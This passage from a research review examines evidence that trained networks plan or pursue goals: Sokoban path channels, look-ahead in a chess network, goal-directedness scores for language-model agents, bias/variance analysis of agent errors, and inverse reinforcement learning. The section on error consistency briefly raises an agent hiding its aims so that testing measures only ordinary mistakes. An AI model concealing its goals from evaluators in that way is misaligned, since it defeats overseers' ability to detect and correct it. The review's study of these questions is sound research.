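| 2 | 90.1 percent | 29.8 percent | 72.7 percent | 30.9 percent |
| 3 | 98.8 percent | 27.8 percent | 80.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between probes, so disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the long one. The real edits still did much better, and after the first step the agent followed the rest of the long route without further direction. That is hard to explain if the network only reacts to the current board. Bush and colleagues also show the agent's plans adapting when walls appear or disappear during play, but they give individual examples rather than a success rate.

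### How the search works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in a similar network that had trained on 10-by-10 boards. They could read the plan without probes. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 hold parts of paths. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent when the researchers erased what these 59 carried over from earlier steps, and by 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels erased.

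The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Small filters respond to the picture of the board and mark the first steps of possible paths beside the player, the boxes and the targets.
2. Other filters lengthen these paths a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight on.
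3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the channels, which stop a path from running through them.
4. The filters that lengthen paths also spread these negative values back along a blocked path. Its last few steps fade, and an alternative can take their place.
5. If several directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.
6. A final group of channels picks out the next move at the player's position.

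Because plans grow over several ticks, extra time should help the network, whereas it would not help a table of memorised moves. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the solve rate rises by 4.7 percent if the network receives the first picture ten times before it acts. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the plans they read from its memory became steadily better predictions of its later actions. They also found that, among copies saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more readable plans tended to gain more from waiting.

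The network favors short routes without computing their length. If a path grows by one square at each end in every round, a route of six pushes is complete after three rounds and a route of ten pushes after five, so the shorter one connects first and suppresses the other. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of path length in the values of the path channels. They used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

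Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. It searches and discards paths that fail, but it is less clear whether it represents an objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the values in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is, but acknowledge important differences. The network also settles on the first route that connects, which looks more like Simon's satisficing than a comparison of scores. If goal optimisation is taken more broadly to mean selecting actions by where they lead, the evidence for it is much stronger here than for the maze mouse.

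### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can search step by step because it runs the same layers repeatedly. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, has 15 layers and runs each one once. In normal play, it suggests moves to a separate program that explores them. Training teaches the network to predict how often this program will visit each move. Its training objective is therefore to predict the result of a search.

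*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network looks ahead by itself. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because simple heuristics should be less useful on them.

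For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands, such as h4, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

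One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking this one attention value, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Other heads carry information between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of a future move as well as the move itself. A probe could also read the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, against 15 percent in a network with random weights.

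Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to later moves and alternative lines. Cruz found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth move, and weak signs that it looks ahead to the seventh. In 609 positions where the network rated two lines about equally, disturbing the squares of one line often made it favour the other.

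But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head from the earlier study mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and more when the line led to checkmate. A different head was more active in longer lines without a checkmate. A general search procedure wouldn't need separate parts for these cases, but a collection of learned multi-move patterns might. However, the main head treated similar patterns alike whether they occurred early or late in a line, which suggests some generality. Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

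### Forgotten puzzles

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activations directly into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move higher. They call these forgotten puzzles. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

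With so many layers, one might pick the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles in which the network, given the correct first move, assigned each of the winner's later moves a probability above 50 percent. They repeated the tests of look-ahead and found that the network still looked ahead in these puzzles, although it played a different move. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, as did its connection to the first move's square. Probes could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

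The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in 45.6 percent. In 68.3 percent, the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. In 63.4 percent, the right move was still ahead after the attention step of the last layer, so the final step reversed the choice.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions after its mistaken move and after the correct one, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 percent of cases. Each rating takes a separate run, so these ratings aren't available when the network selects a move. An agent that selected moves by comparing them would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes.

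Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. They measured how the moves favoured at each layer affected king safety and threats, and found that these moves became increasingly cautious in late layers. They altered activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, and random changes helped much less.

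With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than uncover suppressed answers. Bold moves are often correct in puzzles, so any change that favours them will solve some. The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that it does so only by overriding a solution the network had already found.

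When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits. The training objective would therefore have taught the network to play that move if it had trained on these positions, but they think such positions probably never came up. The last layer is very useful in ordinary games. Moves read from the layer before it earned a rating of 1,670 in their tournament, against 2,268 for the full network. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with that advantage should score about 97 percent.

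The override resembles the cipher errors in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, where a common word replaced the correct one. A network with the goal of winning would be expected to play the checkmate, whereas one following a preference learned from ordinary games would be expected to play the quiet move. Counting how often comparable sacrifices succeed in Leela's training games would directly test the environmental explanation.

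### When training produces planning

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model predicts search when a network faces many cases that no short rule covers. Sokoban and chess fit this description, because positions vary widely and a move that looks good by a simple rule can lose the game. The maze's walls also varied, but its cheese was always in the same region.

All three networks seem to compute what varied in training and to have fixed tendencies that reflect what stayed the same. The mouse can navigate around new walls but is still drawn to the region where the cheese was during training. The Sokoban network finds paths between new arrangements of boxes and targets, but its preference for short paths is built into how it extends them, and its filters suit the size of the boards it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues had to strengthen those filters by a factor of 1.4 before the network could maintain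 a plan on a 40-by-40 level. Leela's network calculates particular lines of play but also has a general tendency towards caution, which usually helps.

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and what a network learns also depends on its architecture. Filters that treat every square alike and run repeatedly make it easy to learn to extend a path. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

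The missing experiment is to retrain the Sokoban network where planning gives no advantage. It could train on a few levels repeated millions of times, or on levels where no push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The urn experiments suggest that repeating a few levels would favour memorised routes. If search disappeared in these conditions and returned with varied levels where mistakes can't be undone, that would be strong evidence that planning is an adaptation to an environment that rewards it.

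This is already the most plausible explanation, since nobody built the search into the network and training rewarded only the results. The goal explanation would still be necessary, though. Knowing the training levels is enough to explain why the agent searches and why it prefers straight paths, but predicting its next move when a wall appears also requires knowing that it is searching for a way to get a box to a target.

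## Language-model agents: consistent goals or inconsistent errors

The Sokoban network always has the same goal, and researchers can list the levels it trained on. A language-model agent, which acts by writing commands and reads the result of each before writing the next, instead gets its goal from a prompt that it first sees after training. It has learned from vast amounts of text and then from further training that companies often keep private, so outsiders cannot list the situations that shaped it.

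This makes an environmental explanation harder to use, because "it does what worked in training" predicts little about a task that may resemble nothing in training. "It is trying to do what the prompt asks" gives a definite prediction, but that prediction is reliable only if the agent keeps working towards the goal over many steps and uses the abilities it has.

### Performance and ability

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only unused ability against an agent. Their score is

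GD = (E[*R* of the agent] − E[*R* of random actions]) / (E[*R* of the best policy] − E[*R* of random actions]),

where *R* is the total reward and "the best policy" means the best one open to an agent with the same relevant abilities. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, however limited they are, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose an agent has three blocks, 6, 8 and 9 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The reward is the tower's height. The best tower is 17 cm tall, and a random pair averages 15.33 cm. The agent measures poorly, so even at its best it builds the 17 cm tower in only half of its attempts, the 15 cm tower in 30 percent and the 14 cm tower in 20 percent. That averages 15.8 cm, which is 0.47 cm better than random. If the agent achieves this average, it gains as much as its measuring ability allows, so its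 score is 0.47/0.47 = 1, although it fails half the time. Another agent measures perfectly but gets the same average through carelessness. It could have gained 1.67 cm over random, so its score is 0.47/1.67 = 0.28.

Everitt and colleagues estimated abilities by giving models the parts of a task separately. In their tower task, the blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall. An agent could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent. In one test, the agent only had to report a block's height. The researchers then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size as in that test but otherwise chose perfectly in the tower task, and used its average result as the best policy's reward.

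They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Besides the tower task, the agents had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, build such towers despite interference, and do the same with blocks they had to measure first. The interference was a 20 percent chance that a random action would replace the agent's own and a 20 percent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt would appear.

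No model built the towers perfectly under interference. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored close to 1 on this task because they built as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect when it only had to build a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others in the larger task.

Most models fell short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. An agent that measures an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block once each will rank them wrongly about 20 percent of the time, but less than 1 percent of the time if it measures each block nine times. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than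 any block in the experiment.

Everitt and colleagues checked that the longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop. They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which helped but left it well short of what its abilities allowed. One explanation they consider is that companies train models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. If so, the agent may be weighing brevity against accuracy or may have a habit of stopping early, and its score would be the same in both cases.

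A high score is also ambiguous, because the fixed-rule mouse earns the full reward on the open grid and so scores 1 there without having a goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes agents try harder on the small tests than on the large tasks. An agent that took only one reading in both would seem to be bad at measuring, even if it could have done better. The study does show that these models often failed to use abilities they had. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests a stable difference between them, at least when they stack blocks.

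### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues both scored a model's behaviour and probed its activations, in a setting much like the grid mouse's. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a grid written as text. The model reasoned in writing and then chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops.

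The agent chose the optimal move 97 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 percent of the time in the largest. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. A rule such as "go up and right" would fail these tests, so the agent's moves must depend on where the goal is.

They then added objects that looked like goals. The agent always fetched the key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked the way, but when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. It rarely made a wrong move in these grids, but 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time, although it might have favoured that side even without a key.

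Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its training environment would then explain its pull towards keys, which the prompted goal doesn't predict, much as the maze mouse's environment explains its pull towards the top right. Testing this would mean changing how often keys matter in the training text and retraining the model, which is far more expensive than retraining the mouse.

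To see what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason. For each square, the probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and it was right about 70 percent of the time. On 11-by-11 grids, its accuracy was 76 percent, compared with 39 percent for a simpler, linear probe. The probes placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they often missed walls.

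The researchers then checked whether the agent's moves were optimal on the true grid and on the map decoded by the probe. If the agent acts on an inaccurate map, some of its mistakes should be optimal on that map.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100 percent | 95 percent | no mistakes |
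| 0.2 | 95 percent | 89 percent | 88 percent |
| 0.4 | 89 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |
| 0.6 | 87 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.8 | 84 percent | 75 percent | 48 percent |
| 1 (maze) | 67 percent | 66 percent | 37 percent |

The behavioural and internal evidence agree best when there are few walls. The agent then usually moves towards the goal, and most of its mistakes make sense if it has the goal's position slightly wrong. In mazes, most mistakes don't fit the decoded map. The evidence that the agent has a goal is therefore weakest in mazes, where going around walls matters most and planning would be easiest to distinguish from simply moving closer.

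If the agent acted on the decoded map, its moves should also fit that map better than the true grid. On average they fitted it slightly worse (82.5 percent, against 87 percent for the true grid). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to limiting the probe to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, which would improve the fit for any agent.

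The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves all at once from its activations. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 percent using activations from afterwards. With the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar, since a decoder could compute a few moves itself from the goal's approximate location. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better, which is some evidence that the decoders weren't computing the moves themselves.

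The patching results were weaker than those for the Sokoban network. Arghal and colleagues copied the grid, moved the agent or the goal in the copy, and patched activations from a run on the copy into a run on the original. This changed the agent's moves only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. Patching single layers at positions like those the probes had read had no effect, so there is no direct evidence that the model uses the map the probes found. The model may do much of its planning in writing, since it can refer back to the grid as it reasons.

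The study uses one model and grids that the agent can see in full. When the researchers hid squares until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also returned to dead ends and mostly ignored its earlier moves when it reasoned. Arghal and colleagues suggest that neither model had trained on similar problems. The tests were informal, but they illustrate why a failure in a new setting may reflect an agent's training more than its goals.

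### Splitting errors into bias and variance

One way to look for a wrong goal in an agent that often fails is to check whether it fails in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance. In the earlier comparison of heuristics with regression, variance came from training a method on different samples. Here the weights stay fixed, and variance comes from randomness in the model's choice of words and, in some tests, from different examples in the prompt. Error incoherence is the total variance across a set of tasks divided by the total error. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and variance as behaviour that serves no consistent objective.

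One task was SWE-bench, where an agent fixes faults in real software and automatic tests check the result. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so if a test passes in a share *p* of runs, the average squared error is 1 − *p*. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error incoherence for a single test is *p*. An agent that always passes half of the tests and always fails the others has an error incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each test half of the time has an error incoherence of 0.5, even though both pass 50 percent overall.

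The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on SWE-bench, multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Among repeated attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than the median were also much less consistent in their errors than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

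Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As transformer size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

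Averaging the answers from several runs of o4-mini made variance fall in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. An agent that deletes a file or sends a message can't usually average its actions in this way.

### Consistent errors without a goal

Interpreting bias as a wrong objective is the weakest part of the argument. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's researchers agreed in a reply.

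The same problem arises for systems that work well in training. On the walled grid, the fixed-rule mouse gets stuck at (5,3) in every run, so all of its error is bias. On the open grid with the cheese at (1,5), the fixed-rule mouse and the corner-seeker each reach the cheese by luck in one run out of 16, so both have an error incoherence of 1/16, even though only the corner-seeker has a goal. Leela's network rates the moves in a given position the same way every time, so its mistakes in the forgotten puzzles would also be pure bias. The best explanation for those mistakes is a learned preference for caution.

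High variance doesn't rule out a goal either. A mouse could toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between (1,5) and (5,1), then plan the shortest route there. If the cheese is at (1,5), the mouse would succeed half the time and have an error incoherence of 0.5, but it would pursue a goal in every run. In reply to the criticism, one of the researchers said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they hadn't studied consistency within a single run, which is a separate matter. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player would have high variance.

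The link with long reasoning is the most robust of the findings, but it may reveal little about the effects of reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that some questions have more answers that a long chain of reasoning can make plausible. A model might also reason longer in the runs where it is less sure. Hägele and colleagues' results favour this kind of explanation. When they raised the amount of reasoning allowed, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore seems to be more a sign of inconsistency than a cause of it.

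More mistakes don't automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error, since a test that an agent fails every time adds only bias. This is an objection to one commenter's view that the result was obvious because agents make more mistakes on harder tasks.

RobertM also objected that the paper emphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent, although consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. The researchers defended their results but revised their blog post, which now calls the relationship between size and consistency "inconsistent". Error incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even when an agent's squared bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and variance from 0.1 to 0.01, error incoherence rises from 50 to 91 percent.

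These tasks may not have been able to reveal a wrong goal. Each has known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training rewarded roughly the right thing in each. They expect bias to dominate where the training objective itself is wrong. RobertM adds that an agent hiding its aims could look well-meaning but inconsistent during testing. A researcher replied that such an agent would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. But unless the tests include situations where the agent acts on those aims, they would measure only its ordinary mistakes.

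*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes to sort failures by what corrects them. If repeating an earlier fact just before the decision corrects an agent's behaviour, the agent had lost track of that fact. If the agent acts well once offered a way to ask for more information, it had failed to look for information it needed. An agent may also know all the relevant facts and still choose badly. The post reports no results, but Everitt and colleagues' agents, which measured too little, are a plausible example of failing to look.

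An intervention like the walls in the mouse's grid would help to interpret consistent errors. An experimenter could block the steps that led to the unwanted outcome and see whether the agent reaches it by another route.

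## Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of near-optimal behaviour

Consistent errors can suggest that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, but measuring their consistency doesn't identify the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to try to infer it from behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward. IRL reverses this by searching for a reward that would explain a given policy.

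*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and suggested two uses for a solution. A machine could learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could find out which reward a natural system is optimising. Someone who wants to know whether a trained network has a goal is in the scientist's position.

### What the observer knows and has to assume

Most IRL methods model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) assigns a number to each step from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent's return is *R*₀ + γ*R*₁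 + γ²*R*₂ + …. On the mouse's training grid, the states are the squares, the actions are the four moves, and the reward is 1 for stepping onto (5,5) and 0 for every other step.

In the simplest version of the IRL problem, the observer knows the agent's policy and everything about the process except the reward *R*, and has to infer *R*.

A reward alone doesn't imply any particular behaviour. Suppose an agent always turns right, towards food and away from water. It may want food and be good at getting it, or it may want water and be so bad at getting it that it always turns the wrong way. Both explanations predict the same turns, so watching for longer doesn't help. To infer what the agent wants from its turns, an observer has to assume something about how well it pursues its reward.

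*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption a behavioural model and describes the three that most methods use. All three refer to the value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the average return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards.

The simplest model is optimality, under which the agent takes only actions with the highest value:

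π(*a* | *s*) > 0 only if *Q*(*s*, *a*) = max over *b* of *Q*(*s*, *b*).

People make mistakes and have limited information, so this is often unrealistic. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ over *b* of exp(β *Q*(*s*, *b*)).

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, its behaviour approaches optimal.

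The third model is maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Here the agent maximises

E[ Σ over *t* of γ^*t* (*R*ₜ + α *H*(π(· | *s*ₜ))) ],

where *H* is the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions, and α is the weight on entropy. The resulting policy has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value in place of *Q*. The soft value of a state is α ln Σ exp(soft value of each action / α), which is higher when the state offers several good actions.

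Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents can behave differently when two options have the same value. Suppose the left path at a fork leads straight to a prize worth 1, while the right path leads to a second fork, where each branch leads to a prize worth 1. If we ignore discounting, left and right have the same value, so a Boltzmann-rational agent goes right half the time. With α = 1, the soft value is 1 for left and ln(*e* + *e*) = 1.69 for right, so a maximum-entropy agent goes right two thirds of the time. Skalse and Abate defend the maximum-entropy agent's preference as a model of limited minds. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a slower direct train to a faster route that one missed connection would ruin.

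All three models make the near-optimality assumption, that the agent chooses the best action or chooses better actions more often.

### Ninety percent to the right

Suppose an agent at a fork turns right 90 percent of the time, towards food, and left 10 percent of the time, towards water. Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds of turning right are exp(β × (value of right − value of left)). The odds are nine to one, so

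value of right − value of left = ln 9 / β.

The difference in reward is about 2.2 if β is 1 and about 1.1 if β is 2. We can't tell from the turns which value of β is correct, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same. If we instead assume the agent is strictly optimal, the difference is zero, because an optimal agent takes both paths only if they are equally good.

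*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), gives a probability for each possible reward instead of a single answer. Suppose β is 1 and the observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses: right is better by 2.2, the paths are equally good, or left is better by 2.2. After nine right turns and one left, the hypothesis that right is better has a probability of 97.5 percent.

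Now suppose that the agent actually follows the rule "go right" and makes a mistake one time in ten. The observer is still 97.5 percent sure that it prefers food. The calculation allows for uncertainty about which reward the agent pursues, but not about whether it pursues one at all.

Swapping the food and water would help distinguish a preference for food from a rule of going right. The agent would still turn right 90 percent of the time, and an observer who looked only at the new turns would conclude that it preferred water. An observer who pooled both sets of turns would find that no preference between food and water fits them, since the best estimate would be indifference, which predicts 50 percent right turns. But if the observer also allowed a reward for being on the right-hand side, that reward would fit both sets perfectly, because it restates the rule "go right" as a desire.

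### Many rewards fit even when the model is correct

Even if the agent really is optimal, its behaviour doesn't determine its reward. Ng and Russell proved this for rewards that depend only on the state. Label the actions so that the policy takes *a*₁ in every state, and let *P*ₐ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under action *a*. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the policy is optimal exactly when

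(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

in every state and for every other action *a*. The product (*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* lists the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every policy optimal. If one reward meets it, so do any positive multiple of that reward and the same reward with a constant added to every state. To choose among the remaining candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the observed actions much better than the alternatives, and rewards that were zero in most states. These criteria are reasonable, but they are the analyst's preferences rather than evidence about the agent.

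Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows β and the exact probability of every action. For example, one traveller might be indifferent to railway stations, while another gains 3 points on entering a station and loses 3 on leaving it. Without discounting, the second traveller's gain and loss cancel on every trip through a station, so both travellers make the same choices on journeys that end elsewhere. If the line closed and journeys had to end at a station or a bus stop, the second traveller would choose the station.

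Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how people use the inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate similarly find that under all three models, the ambiguity is harmless if people use the reward in the environment where they inferred it, but there is no guarantee that it will work in a new one. Yet *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists transfer to new situations and other agents as a main reason to infer a reward instead of copying a policy.

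Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that seeing an agent act with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reduces the ambiguity about its reward. They analysed agents that maximise entropy as well as reward, and their result applies only if the agent pursues the same reward throughout.

### Three answers about the mouse

If each state of the open training grid includes only the mouse's position, a reward for reaching the corner and a reward for reaching the cheese are the same function. They differ only if each state also includes the cheese's position, which never changed in training. A method that minimises the number of rewarded states would then select a third function, which gives a reward only when the mouse and the cheese are both at (5,5). This function gives the mouse no reason to go anywhere when the cheese is elsewhere.

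Any method that receives only the training policy must also assign the fixed rule the same reward as the two planners, and so attributes a goal to it. On the walled grid, the fixed-rule mouse gets stuck at (5,3). An observer who saw it only on that grid and assumed its behaviour was optimal could conclude that it wanted to be there.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also infer a misleading reward for a mouse that does have a goal. Suppose the penalty for wasted moves is so large that only the 70 shortest routes to the corner matter. If the corner is the only reward, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1 in 70. But the corner-seeker's coin tosses take it along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side in 1 episode out of 16. To match this, the method has to add a reward for travelling along the top and right-hand edges. The corner-seeker doesn't prefer those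 edges, and the extra reward only makes up for the difference between its coin tosses and the model's assumption about how agents choose.

### Rational analysis in reverse

Anderson's rational analysis fixes the goal and predicts behaviour. IRL fixes the assumption of near-optimal behaviour and infers the goal.

In rational analysis, a wrong assumption about the goal tends to produce a wrong prediction, so the analyst has to revise something. In IRL, the inferred reward can change to fit the behaviour, so a wrong assumption may go unnoticed. In the earlier berry example with a two-minute walk, three minutes in a patch yield 18 berries and four minutes yield 20. Suppose an animal stays for all four minutes because it discounts later berries. An observer who assumes that it maximises its average yield without discounting can still explain this by adding a penalty of *k* berries for each walk.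 Staying for the fourth minute is then better than leaving after the third if (20 − *k*)/6 > (18 − *k*)/5, or *k* > 8. The observer would wrongly conclude that the animal hates walking, when it only cares about berries.

Wispinski and colleagues could avoid this mistake because they knew their agents' discount rates. Analysts sometimes infer people's goals too, but without knowing their discount rates. For example, Chater and Oaksford used an informal version of IRL when they changed the goal they assumed for the beer-drinking rule.

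An observer can still test an IRL result by using the inferred reward to predict behaviour in a new environment. A reward for reaching the corner wrongly predicts that the fixed-rule mouse will go around the walls. Used this way, IRL becomes a rational analysis, with the inferred reward as the goal in step 1.

### Reconstructing a reward for polite text

Trained language models seem well suited to IRL, because researchers can choose the training reward and check whether the method recovers it. Companies commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model, fitted to human judgements, scores each output. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024, since revised), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues applied IRL to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, and tried to recover a reward that discouraged toxic language.

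They began with a simple demonstration in which a model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is …" with an adjective. Before RLHF, 151 of 500 completions used adjectives from their list of toxic words, and afterwards none did. They then fitted a reward that scored the new model's non-toxic completions above the old model's toxic ones. This reward separated toxic from non-toxic completions fairly well, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its ranking of the completions did not closely match the true reward's, with a rank correlation of only 0.40.

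For the main experiment, they fitted the reward

*R*(output) = *w* · *h*(output) + *b*,

where *h* is the base model's internal representation of the text, and *w* and *b* are the only weights that they trained. They used 1,500 sentences that already had toxicity labels. The non-toxic sentences served as examples of the trained model's behaviour and the toxic ones as examples of the original's, a setup they describe as learning from perfect demonstrations. The inferred rewards classified 84 percent of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger.

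These figures are weak evidence that the method recovered the training reward. Both inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly more often than the training reward did, whereas an exact copy would have made the same mistakes as the training reward. The demonstrations were also far better than the larger model's behaviour. In one test, that model's probability of producing toxic text was 23.7 percent before RLHF and 22.2 percent after. Most of what the inferred reward captured probably came from the labels. An appendix reports that the smaller model's reward caught only 50 percent of the toxic test sentences and passed 99.2 percent of the others, which would be about 75 percent accuracy on a balanced test.

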